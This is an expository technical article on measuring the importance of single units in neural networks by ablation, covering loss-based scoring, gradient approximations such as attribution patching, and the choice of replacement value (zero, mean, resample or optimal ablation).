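# Measuring the importance of single units in neural networks by ablation, and how that importance is spread across layers

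## Units, layers and the idea of erasing one

Unit ablation measures how much a trained neural network depends on one small part of itself. An experimenter picks a single number inside the network, overwrites it so that it no longer varies with the input, runs the network on a set of examples and records how much worse the answers become. Repeating this for each number ranks the network's parts by importance. The idea comes from brain research, where scientists damage tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. Computer scientists adopted it in the late 1980s, largely to decide which parts of a network they could discard, and from 2016 researchers also used it to interpret networks that process language.

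### Layers and units

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers), computes a new vector from it and passes that on, until the last layer produces the answer. A unit is one position in such a vector, and its activation is the number at that position for a particular input.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained small networks of this sort to label words, for instance with their part of speech or suffix. When the task was to label a word on its own, the network had an input layer of 50 numbers representing that word, two intermediate layers of 50 units each, and an output layer. The input and intermediate layers together had 150 units that could be erased.

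The 50 input numbers have a different origin from the other hundred. They come from word2vec or GloVe, two methods that turn a large body of text into one vector per word, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. That work was over before anyone trained a tagger. An input dimension, meaning one coordinate of this first vector, therefore arrives with its content already settled, and training on the task determines only how much use the later layers make of it. A hidden unit, meaning one coordinate of an intermediate layer, gets its content from the task itself. It computes

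h = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀ + b),

where the x's are the activations in the layer below, the w's are weights, b is a constant (the bias) and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts the weights and the bias, and with them what the unit responds to. Anyone who compares the input layer with a hidden layer is thus comparing two different origins as well as two different depths.

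In convolutional networks, a common design for images, an entire feature map counts as one unit. A feature map is the grid of numbers produced by sliding a single set of weights, called a filter, across the image. Because every number in the grid comes from the same weights, it is natural to erase the whole map at once.

### The probability of the correct answer and the loss

A network that classifies its input outputs a probability for every possible answer. Suppose a part-of-speech tagger reads the word "walks" in "she walks home" and gives "verb" a probability of 0.80, "noun" 0.15 and all other tags a combined 0.05. The loss on this example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, "verb", which is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22 nats. A nat is the natural-log counterpart of a bit. The loss is zero when the probability of the correct answer is 1, and it grows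 without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Erasing a hidden unit lowers the probability of "verb" to 0.50 and raises that of "noun" to 0.40. The loss is now −ln 0.50, or 0.69, which is 0.47 nats higher than before. The unit's importance score is the average of this change in loss over many examples. The score can be negative. If the probability of "verb" had risen to 0.85 instead, the loss would have fallen by 0.06, and the network would have done slightly better on this word without the unit.

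Accuracy, the share of examples on which the top-ranked answer is correct, would not have shown any of this, because "verb" stays on top throughout. The logarithm also measures changes in probability as ratios. A fall from 0.80 to 0.40 lowers the log-probability by 0.69 nats, and so does a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, although the second hardly matters to anyone who uses the tagger.

### What erasing a unit means

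Ablation, or erasure, replaces a unit's value in a trained network with one that does not depend on the current input, and leaves every other weight unchanged. Li and colleagues set the value directly to zero. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, instead set all the weights leading into a unit to zero. Their small network had no biases, so this also made the unit's output zero for every input. Other replacement values are possible, and using zero is not always harmless.

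Ablation differs from probing, in which a researcher records activations over thousands of sentences and trains a separate classifier to predict some property from them, such as the tense of the verb. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond: a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, yet nothing in the pond depends on the word. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, give an example from machine translation. Vanmassenhove and colleagues could predict tense from a translation network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time, so some of the tense information in the vectors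 did not reach the output. Ablation tests for use, because overwriting a unit has no effect on the output if no later computation depends on its value.

Ablating a unit also differs from training a network that never had it. Ablation measures how much a particular trained network relies on the unit, while retraining without it measures how much the task needs what the unit supplied. Li and colleagues ran both experiments on GloVe vectors. In the trained networks, one input dimension, the 31st, dominated almost every task. When they removed that dimension and retrained, the 26th became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop, so the tasks could be learned without dimension 31 even though the original networks relied heavily on it.

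Retraining can also hide the damage that ablation causes. Meyes and colleagues erased filters in VGG-19, a large image classifier, and then resumed training the damaged network. Most of the lost accuracy came back within a single round of training, even when they had erased up to 80% of the filters in one layer. Measuring importance after this recovery would have made those filters look dispensable.

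### From brain lesions to networks

Brain researchers had argued for decades over what lesions show. The psychologist Karl Lashley removed varying amounts of animals' cortex and measured what they could still learn or remember. He concluded that intact tissue could take over the work of destroyed tissue, which he called equipotentiality. Under his companion principle of mass action, performance of a complex function falls "in proportion to the extent of brain injury", as quoted in W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*. He did not claim this for every function. Lashley and Wiley's *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* reports in its introduction an all-or-nothing relation between some areas and some abilities, and a close relation between injury size and loss for other abilities.

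The evidence for the general principles was also weaker than their fame suggests. *Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) re-sorted the animals in Lashley's 1929 retention data by the location of the lesion as well as its size. Damage to the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, produced deficits that were relatively independent of total lesion size, so location mattered, at least there. In artificial networks it is also uncertain whether a function sits in a few places or is spread thinly over many, but the experimenter can remove exactly one unit and put it back afterwards.

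In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, ran lesion experiments on their own models. They disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually as the damage grew. This is called graceful degradation, and Millière and Buckner attribute the finding to work from 1987 and 1988. At the time, the term also referred to tolerance of bad input. *The Appeal of PDP*, an introduction to the connectionist programme ("parallel distributed processing"), uses it for a memory network that still retrieves the right person when some of the cues are missing or wrong. That network reserved one unit for each person, so deleting a person's unit would have deleted the links between their name and everything else about them. For a network to tolerate lost units, many units must share in storing each item.

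Experimenters can learn about a network as a whole by damaging it at random, but they learn very little about any one unit. Random damage could still serve as a model of injury. Hinton and Shallice (1991) lesioned a network that they had trained to map the spelling of words to their meanings, and it then made the mixture of visual and semantic errors typical of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that brain damage can cause. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, give the example of a patient who reads "river" as "ocean".

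The importance score for single units goes back to the same years. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, proposed a measure of the relevance of an individual unit, for input and hidden units alike:

relevance of unit i = error without unit i − error with unit i.

Apart from the choice of error function, this is the importance score described above. Mozer and Smolensky explained why looking for units with large outgoing weights, which takes less computation, does not work. The effects of several large weights can cancel out. The units that receive them may already be near the flat end of their squashing function, where extra input changes little, or may themselves have only weak connections onward. A unit with large outgoing weights may also have activity that hardly varies, in which case it does no more than a constant would.

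Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on a toy problem with four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. Input A alone was enough to solve the task. After training, the connection strengths from the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which suggested that the network also relied on B and C. But removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others made almost no difference. The weights reflected the statistics of the training data, and only the removal test showed which input the network needed.

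The obvious drawback was cost. Each unit requires its own pass through all the data, so a network with n units and p training patterns needs on the order of n × p presentations. Mozer and Smolensky got around this by attaching to each unit an imaginary dial, α, that multiplies its output. At α = 1 the unit works normally and at α = 0 it is gone, which makes relevance the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1. If the error changed along a straight line between the two settings, its slope at α = 1 would suffice, and the approximate relevance is

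−∂E/∂α, taken at α = 1.

The procedure that trains networks can compute this slope for all units at once. In the four-input problem, the approximation gave A a value of 0.46, while the true value was 5.36. It identified the right unit but underestimated its value by a factor of more than ten. That error is tolerable for choosing which unit to cut next, but much less so for comparing amounts.

They also found that the choice of error function can reverse the ranking of units. One of their networks had two hidden units. One handled a general rule that by itself gets 15 of the 16 input patterns right, and the other handled the single exception. Measured by the absolute difference between output and target, the approximate relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Measured by the squared difference, it was 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked higher. The slope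 of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches the target, and because the network learned the exception last, that pattern still had the most error and dominated the sum.

The purpose of this work was mostly to trim networks. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network, removed its least relevant unit, retrained it and repeated the process. They noticed that removing a hidden unit often did no serious harm even before retraining, and took this to mean that the network was not distributing its solution over all its hidden units. It could equally mean that several units were doing the same job, and scores from erasing units one at a time cannot distinguish between the two explanations. By 1991, *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation* listed measuring the increase in error when a unit is removed as one of the existing techniques for trimming networks.

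In 2016, Li and colleagues used the measurement to study their networks rather than shrink them. They used the scores to identify which word-vector dimensions a tagger relies on, which words influence a sentiment judgement, and which words make the network's predictions worse. A negative score means that the network would have done better without the erased item.

### The questions a user of the method faces

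Meyes and colleagues erased single units in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The intact network classified 94.6% of digits correctly. Erasing one first-layer unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while erasing another lowered it by 1.4, and three more of the 20 had similarly small effects. These results come from one network trained once, and they are for accuracy, not loss.

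A unit's importance ranking depends on the error measure, the value that replaces its activation and the examples used for testing. Erasing one unit in this network reduced recognition by 25.4 points overall but improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points. That unit would have ranked very differently on a test set made up mostly of fives.

Measuring how importance is spread across layers is harder because it involves two quantities: how much a layer's units matter in total, and how much of that total comes from a few units. Li and colleagues found that importance was concentrated in a few input dimensions and spread more evenly over the hidden units of later layers.

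Units that rank close together in importance can affect recognition in different ways. Erasing either of two other units in the digit classifier lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 11.6 and 14.6 points. Without the first unit, the network's recognition of the digit 1 suffered far more than its recognition of any other digit. Erasing the second made it misread some 1s, 6s and 9s, and the misread digits within each class tended to resemble one another.

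## Computing a unit's score from the change in log-likelihood

### The procedure

Computing an importance score requires a trained network, a set of examples with known answers, and a way to overwrite one activation while the network runs. The measurement has six steps.

1. Run the unaltered network on every example and record the loss S = −ln P, where P is the probability of the correct answer.
2. Set one unit to zero on every example, run the network again and record the new loss, S′.
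3. Take the difference S′ − S for each example.
4. Average the differences over all examples. This is the unit's importance score.
5. Restore the unit and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next one.
6. Rank the units by their scores.

The zero has to replace the output of the squashing function, because that is the number the next layer receives. Setting the function's input to zero would have the same effect for a tanh unit, since tanh(0) = 0, but a logistic unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, would still output 0.5. Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, must be inactive in both runs, or part of the difference in log-likelihood will be due to chance. In a language model, each unit also has a separate value at every word position, so the experimenter must choose which positions to zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores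 Identify?*, erased learned features of language models, each a combination of many units, at every position except the first.

Li and colleagues defined their scores for vector dimensions over training examples and computed their scores for words on test examples. Test examples are safer because a network usually has a lower loss on its training data, and a low S inflates any score that divides by S, as theirs does.

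### Equation 1 and its sign

Li and colleagues expressed each change as a fraction of the example's original loss. Their Equation 1 defines the importance of dimension d as

I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ [S(e, c) − S(e, c, ¬d)] / S(e, c),

where the sum runs over the examples e in a set E, c is the correct label and ¬d means that dimension d is zero. In the notation used above, this is the mean of (S − S′)/S.

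The printed equation has the wrong sign for the way the paper uses it. The paper calls S the log-likelihood but defines it as −log P, which is positive. When erasure makes the prediction worse, S′ is larger than S and the score is negative. Yet the paper treats units with large positive scores as important, and in its captions, a negative score means the network predicts better after the erasure. Removing the minus sign from the definition of S would not fix this, because the numerator and denominator would both change sign and the ratio would stay the same.

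The published numbers suggest what the authors actually computed. They applied the same equation to words in film reviews, and the scores in their tables run from −0.93, for "effective" in a simple recurrent network, to 104, for "masterpiece" in a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions). The printed formula equals 1 − S′/S. A loss cannot be negative, so this quantity can never exceed 1, and a score of 104 is impossible. With the two terms swapped, the formula becomes

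(S′ − S)/S = S′/S − 1,

which has no upper limit and cannot fall below −1. The paper's lists of the most negative words have nearly 150 entries between them, and none is below −1. A plain difference in nats would have no such floor. These networks graded only 45% to 53% of sentences correctly, so one would expect at least a few words whose removal lowered the loss by more than 1 nat.

The authors therefore likely computed S′/S − 1 and printed the terms in the wrong order. This is an inference from the numbers, and the paper's wording is not entirely consistent. At one point it describes the word scores as averages of the log-likelihood difference, without mentioning division. From here on, "relative score" means S′/S − 1.

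On this reading, a score of 104 means that the loss became 105 times as large, which is not necessarily a severe failure. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.99 before the ablation, its loss was 0.01. A loss 105 times that size is 1.06, which corresponds to a probability of 0.35.

### Absolute change, relative change and accuracy

If erasing a unit lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises by 0.588 nats and the relative score is 5.58. On another example, the same erasure lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1. The loss rises by 1.099 nats, almost twice as much, but the relative score is only 0.91 because the original loss was already high. The table adds a third case, in which the network still assigns the correct answer a probability close to 1.

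| Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after | Absolute change (nats) | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 9.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.588 | 5.58 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.204 | 2.303 | 1.099 | 0.91 |

The relative score ranks the fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 above the fall from 0.3 to 0.1, the reverse of their order by absolute change. Examples on which the network was confident therefore dominate an average of relative scores. Here the confident example supplies 86% of the mean relative score of 3.25, but only 35% of the mean absolute change of 0.84 nats. The part-of-speech taggers of Li and colleagues labelled about 91% of words correctly, so their relative scores probably depended mostly on words that were easy to label. The relative score grows without limit as the original loss approaches zero, which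 becomes a practical problem in reasoning models.

The average relative change in loss and the average absolute change can even have opposite signs. Suppose that erasing a unit raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.11 on one example and lowers it from 2.0 to 0.2 on another. The relative changes are +10 and −0.9, with a mean of +4.55, which makes the unit look very important. The absolute changes are +0.1 and −1.8 nats, with a mean of −0.85, so the network does better on average without the unit. The relative score is prone to this because it can rise without limit but cannot fall below −1.

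The absolute change is simpler to interpret. Its average is the rise in the network's mean loss, which is usually the quantity that training minimised. It also converts back into probabilities. If the mean loss rises by 0.84 nats, the geometric mean of the correct answer's probability falls to 43% of its former value. Its weakness is that it gives heavy weight to changes in probabilities that were already tiny. For example, a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 nats to the loss on that example.

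The strongest reason to divide by the original loss is to compare tasks. Li and colleagues compared eight, including part-of-speech tagging with 45 labels and suffix prediction with 250, where their GloVe network was right only 21% of the time. A rise of 0.1 nats means something different in each task. Dividing the total change by the total original loss adjusts for this without favouring confident examples. For the two falls discussed above, this gives 1.687/1.309, or 1.29. One of the eight tasks, predicting the logarithm of a word's frequency, is a regression trained on squared error. The network assigns no probability to a correct label there, so some other loss has to replace S.

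Most users of a classifier care about accuracy, and measuring it requires no choice about logarithms or ratios. It is still used to score single units. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ranks neurons by test accuracy after erasing each one, then checks how many of the top-ranked neurons also have the largest weights. But accuracy on 1,000 test images can change only in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so many units may tie. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) erased neurons cumulatively instead of one at a time for a similar reason. They argued that most networks in practice have far more units than they need, so losing one often has a negligible effect on classification.

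The absolute change in log-likelihood is the best default for ranking the units of one network on one task. Accuracy is worth reporting too, because the loss can rise without any answer changing.

### Negative scores

The reason for a negative score is often easy to guess in the word lists of Li and colleagues. The bidirectional LSTM did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, without the word "bonehead" (−0.82). The word is normally an insult, and the network evidently failed to use the context. The simple recurrent network did better on "hayek is stunning as frida and a star-making project" without "stunning" (−0.83), even though the word and the review are both positive. The reviews have five grades, and this one has the milder of the two positive grades, so "stunning" may have pushed the prediction one grade too high. A negative score in one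 review does not mean that either word is useless to its network in general.

The same happens in language models. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Erasing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, so the feature's importance score on that prompt was −0.14 nats. A feature or unit that favours several plausible continuations will lower the probability of the correct one whenever it favours another more strongly.

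An average score close to zero can mean that a unit has no effect or that its effects cancel out. For example, if erasing a unit raises the loss by 0.6 nats on half of the examples and lowers it by 0.6 on the other half, its score is zero. Recording the spread as well as the mean distinguishes these cases and gives the margin of error. With a standard deviation of 0.6 nats over 100 examples, the standard error of the mean is 0.06, so a score of −0.05 could easily be due to chance. Units with clearly negative scores also affect the output, so a ranking by influence, whether helpful or harmful, should use the absolute value of the score.

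### Estimating every score from one gradient

The one-word taggers of Li and colleagues have 150 units, and the suffix task has 7,752 test words, so one extra pass per unit for each word comes to about 1.2 million runs of a tiny network. A modern computer can do this easily, but the same method takes far more computation in large language models. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) studies models of up to 32 billion parameters, which can have tens of thousands of hidden units in each layer.

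The usual shortcut is still the straight-line approximation that Mozer and Smolensky made with their imaginary dial. Written in terms of a, the unit's activation on some example, this first-order estimate is

S′ − S ≈ −a · ∂S/∂a,

where ∂S/∂a is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation. A single forward and backward pass gives the estimate for every unit on that example. For a replacement value r other than zero, r − a takes the place of −a.

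The estimate can be far off, as it is when P falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Suppose there are only two possible answers, so the network computes P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where the logit z measures the evidence for the correct answer. At P = 0.9, z = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. Suppose also that the unit supplies this entire logit, so erasing the unit sets z to 0 and P to 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − P), which is −0.1 at the starting point. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 2.197 = 0.22 nats, while the true change is 0.588 nats.

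The estimate is too low because the slope steepens from −0.1 at the start to −0.5 at z = 0. For any unit that feeds straight into the logits, the loss curves upwards as a function of the activation, so the straight line runs below the curve and the estimate never exceeds the true change. For units further from the output, the loss can curve either way.

Two refinements make the estimate more accurate. Adding the curvature term, ½a² · ∂²S/∂a², increases it by 0.22 to 0.44. Using the slope with the unit at half strength, where P is 0.75, gives 0.25 × 2.197 = 0.55, but this requires a separate run for each unit, so it no longer reduces computation.

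A single unit rarely supplies an entire logit. If the unit had supplied 0.1 of the 2.197, the estimate would have been 0.0100 nats and the true change 0.0105, an error of about 4%. The method is accurate for small contributions but poor for large ones, which is a problem when searching for the most important units.

### How well the estimates match real erasures

Most published tests concern activation patching, a method closely related to zero ablation. It replaces a component's activation with the value it has on another input and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate that change. In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were, on average, about twice as large as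 the real effects. In the one case that the paper plots in detail, the curve bends downwards, the opposite of the two-answer example, so the straight-line estimate is too large.

Later tests on single units were more favourable. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) replaced activations in language models and measured the log-probability of the correct next word. For a hidden unit's output, after its squashing function, the median error of the estimate was 4.3% in a model with 410 million parameters and 6.2% in one with 2.8 billion. For the weighted sum that enters the function, it was between 33% and 35% in three models. The smaller errors are the relevant ones because ablation replaces the unit's output. The replacement values came from altered inputs, but Zhang and Wang also ran a separate check with zero on several models and tasks, where the median errors ranged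 from 9% to 19%.

Medians also overstate how well the method ranks components, because most components have small effects. Zhang and Wang measured the error for the five components with the largest real effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. Most of these components were attention heads, which move information between word positions in a language model. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

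Guo and colleagues provide the closest test of erasure to zero. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. In four language models, they set one feature at a time to zero and compared the change in the log-probability of the correct answer with the gradient estimate. Among erasures that had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases. How well it predicted the size of the change depended on the model. The correlation between estimated and real changes within a task was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 for the two Gemma models. These features are not single units, so the figures may not carry over exactly.

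The estimate has to multiply each example's activation by that example's own slope, because activations and slopes vary together and averaging the slopes first discards that relationship. When Guo and colleagues replaced each prompt's own slope with the average slope over similar prompts, the mean error doubled in GPT-2 and nearly quadrupled in Llama-3.1-8B.

Two other tests support the same conclusion. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scaled down a language model's entire activation vector at one word position and one layer. Among the positions that mattered most, the median fall in the answer's log-likelihood stayed within about 10% of the straight-line prediction, though the sample was only eight worked arithmetic problems. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and real patching effects in two networks that control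 robots. In one, the correlation was 0.946. In the other, for changes to the direction named in the instruction, the estimate was strongly positive where the real effect was negative.

One remedy, used in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), is to replace the ordinary gradient with a modified one, on the grounds that gradients in deep networks are unstable. Zhang and Wang instead add the curvature term, which requires one more backward pass. This lowered the median error from about a third to between 12% and 16% for the weighted sums entering hidden units, but made almost no difference for the units' outputs. On one task where the replacements changed the activations a lot, the correction overshot and raised the error for the top five components from 22% to 47%.

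Zhang and colleagues correct the errors in low-compute estimates with a small number of real measurements. In an illustrative test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Recurring errors do not cancel out when an importance score is averaged over many examples, but they are easy to correct. The experimenter measures the real effects on a few prompts, computes each component's average error there, and adds it to that component's average estimate on the other prompts. On a task of completing factual sentences, this reduced the error of the averages for attention heads by 75% to 79%.

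Anyone short of computing time can therefore estimate every unit's score from gradients and then erase only the top-ranked units. This method misses any important unit whose score the gradient wrongly puts near zero. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of this error: attention can be so saturated that its gradient is almost zero, and positive and negative effects can cancel in the gradient. The paper also patches random groups of the low-ranked components, which puts a statistical limit on how large an effect the estimates could have missed.

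## Choosing the value that replaces the unit's activation

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with another number, because the next layer's weighted sum still requires a value in that position. Later layers process the replacement like any other activation. The rise in loss therefore reflects both the removal of the information the activation carried about the current input and the effect of the particular number that replaced it, but only the lost information is relevant to how much the network relies on the unit.

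Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can happen when the replacement is a normal value for some other input, so the network responds partly as if it had received that input. It can also happen when the replacement clashes with the values of other units. The combination never came up in training, so there is no reason to expect a sensible output. Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and spoofing with a network that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and a single component that distinguishes them. Without that component's information, the network can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss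 is infinite.

No replacement value is certain to avoid spoofing. Li and Janson point out that one can usually work out a unit's value almost exactly from the other units in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of activations that the network has never produced. How much harm this does depends on how the later layers respond.

### Two units under four replacements

Researchers mostly choose among four replacements. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, drawn at random. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, sets it to the constant that gives the lowest loss.

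Suppose a tagger labels each word as a verb or a noun, half of the words are verbs, and the label depends on only one unit. The unit's activation a is 4.5 for verbs and 3.5 for nouns, so its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 0.5. The logit for "verb" is 2(a − 4), which is +1 for verbs and −1 for nouns. The intact network gives the correct label a probability of 0.73, and its loss is 0.31.

Mean ablation moves this unit by one standard deviation, to 4. The logit becomes 0, both answers get a probability of 0.5, and the loss rises by 0.38 nats because the network has no evidence for either answer. Zero ablation moves the unit by about eight standard deviations. The logit becomes −8 for every word, so the network labels everything a noun with near certainty. Its loss on nouns is almost zero, but its loss on each verb is 8 nats, so the average loss rises by 3.69 nats. That is almost ten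 times the increase under mean ablation, although both replacements remove the same information. Accuracy would be about 50% in both cases, because the network gets only the nouns right after zero ablation and has to guess after mean ablation.

Another tagger has to pick out adverbs, which make up one word in ten. One of its units has an activation a of 5 for adverbs and 0 for all other words, and the logit for "adverb" is 2a − 5. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for both units.

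| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb unit (4.5 or 3.5) | 3.69 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Adverb unit (5 or 0) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Which of the two units is more important depends on the replacement value. The verb unit is more important under zero and optimal ablation, and the adverb unit under mean and resample ablation. The gap is by far the largest under zero ablation, where it comes almost entirely from the verb unit's high average activation.

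### Zero ablation

Zero ablation requires no data and shows what happens when a unit outputs zero. This is a reasonable test for a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero whenever its input is negative and so may be inactive on most examples. It is less reasonable for a unit that is never near zero, such as the verb unit or a word-vector dimension with a large average. Zero is also an unusual value for a tanh unit whose activation is usually around 0.9, although the unit can output it.

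Li and Janson note that zero comes close to meaning "no information" in a network trained with dropout, because the network has already learned to work with some units silenced. Ablation scores from such a network are therefore more accurate, but dropout also encourages the network to spread the same computation over several units, which lowers the importance of each.

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared zero with the mean as replacement values in convolutional ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ablated more and more feature maps, setting each either to zero or to its mean, calculated separately for every position in the map. Setting maps to zero did significantly less damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

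This is the opposite of what happened to the verb unit, probably because a ReLU often outputs zero but may rarely output its mean. The adverb unit has this pattern. Replacing its activation with zero changes nothing on 90% of words and moves the activation by 0.5 on average, whereas replacing it with the mean of 0.5 changes it on every word, by 0.9 on average. But the mean still raises the loss less for that unit, so the frequency of the value cannot be the whole explanation. Morcos and colleagues also erased many maps together, which lets many small, constant signals add up in the later layers. Their result is a good reason not to assume that the mean is less damaging, but it does not establish which replacement is less damaging when one unit is ablated at a time.

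### Mean ablation

The experimenter finds the mean by running the intact network over a dataset and averaging the unit's activations. Replacing the unit's activation with this mean keeps its usual contribution to the next layer and removes only its variation. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the output depends linearly on the activation and the loss is the squared distance from the original output. Neither condition holds for a network with squashing functions and a logarithmic loss. The mean happened to be optimal for the verb unit because the unit's two values were equally common and equally far from the point where the logit is zero.

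The mean also depends on the dataset. If 90% of the words had been verbs, the verb unit's mean would have been 4.4, and mean ablation would have made every word look like a verb. In language models, a unit's typical activation can change with its position in the text, so Li and Janson calculated a separate mean for each position from 20,000 samples. Because the prompts differed in length, only the longest reached the last position. The mean there was that prompt's own activation, so using it would have removed nothing. They pooled the later positions to avoid this. The same problem can occur in any small dataset when the experimenter calculates the mean on the examples used for scoring.

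### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen donor input. The replacement is always a value that the unit produces, so this method suits experiments that aim to keep the unit's normal behaviour and break only its connection to the current input. The score varies with the donor, so a stable score requires averaging over many donors.

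The weakness of resampling is that the donor's activation is evidence for the wrong input. For the verb unit, the donor is a word of the same kind half of the time, and nothing changes. The rest of the time the logit flips and the loss rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1 nat, which gives the average of 0.50 in the table. With no evidence, the loss would have risen by only 0.38. The adverb unit's donor is of the wrong kind only 18% of the time, but each mismatch raises the loss by 5 nats, so the unit's score is almost three times as high as under optimal ablation. A unit's score under resampling therefore depends on how strongly the later layers respond to its signal, as well as on the information it carries.

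A related method, counterfactual ablation, replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a second input that differs only in the feature of interest, such as the same sentence with different names. This replacement conflicts less with the activations of other units, but researchers have to design suitable input pairs for each task. It also removes only part of the unit's information, because the replacement still depends on the current input.

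### Where each replacement falls in the unit's normal range

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked out how far each replacement takes a unit from its natural values. They used pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, one true and one false, and asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two hidden units carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. If such a unit has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value v is

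λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a.

The original activation has a dose of +1, the partner's activation has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between them has a dose of 0. Doses between −1 and +1 lie in the natural window.

For the verb unit, with a verb as the input and a noun as its partner, m is 4 and Δ is −1. Replacing the activation with zero therefore gives a dose of −8, far outside the window on the noun side. The size of this dose matches the eight standard deviations only because this unit's standard deviation is half the contrast, which is not true of units in general. Replacing the activation with the mean gives a dose of 0, and resampling gives +1 or −1 with equal probability.

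In the real models, the mean was neutral on average over a balanced set of statements, but not for every pair. When a pair's contrast is small, even a short distance from its midpoint gives a large dose. If the verb unit's activations were 4.6 for one verb and 4.4 for the matching noun, replacing them with the mean of 4 would give a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value under mean ablation. Resampling from a balanced pool should give doses with a variance of at least 1, and Ahmad and colleagues measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48.

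The dose matters because later units respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions, most of them single units, and found that for 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the dose inside the natural window. In 52 of these, the change worked against the damage. Part of what looks like a network repairing itself after ablation is therefore a fixed response whose size depends on the replacement value. However, this linear relationship holds only inside the window, and all four models did the same true-or-false task. For other tasks, there may be no obvious way to pair inputs, in which case it is simpler to measure how many standard deviations the replacement is from the unit's mean.

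### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson wanted to know how well the network could have done without the component's information, with everything else left unchanged. They therefore search for the constant

a* = the value of c that minimises the average loss when the component always equals c.

The search for the best constant, a*, starts from the mean and uses stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train networks, while keeping all the weights fixed. No other replacement that is independent of the input has a lower expected loss. If the replacement is random, as in resampling, its expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might draw, none of which is lower than the loss from a*. Any loss beyond that of a* must come from spoofing, since a* also contains no information about the input.

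For the adverb unit, a* is 1.40, an activation the unit never has. At this value the network gives "adverb" a probability of 10% for every word, which is the right answer if you know only how common adverbs are.

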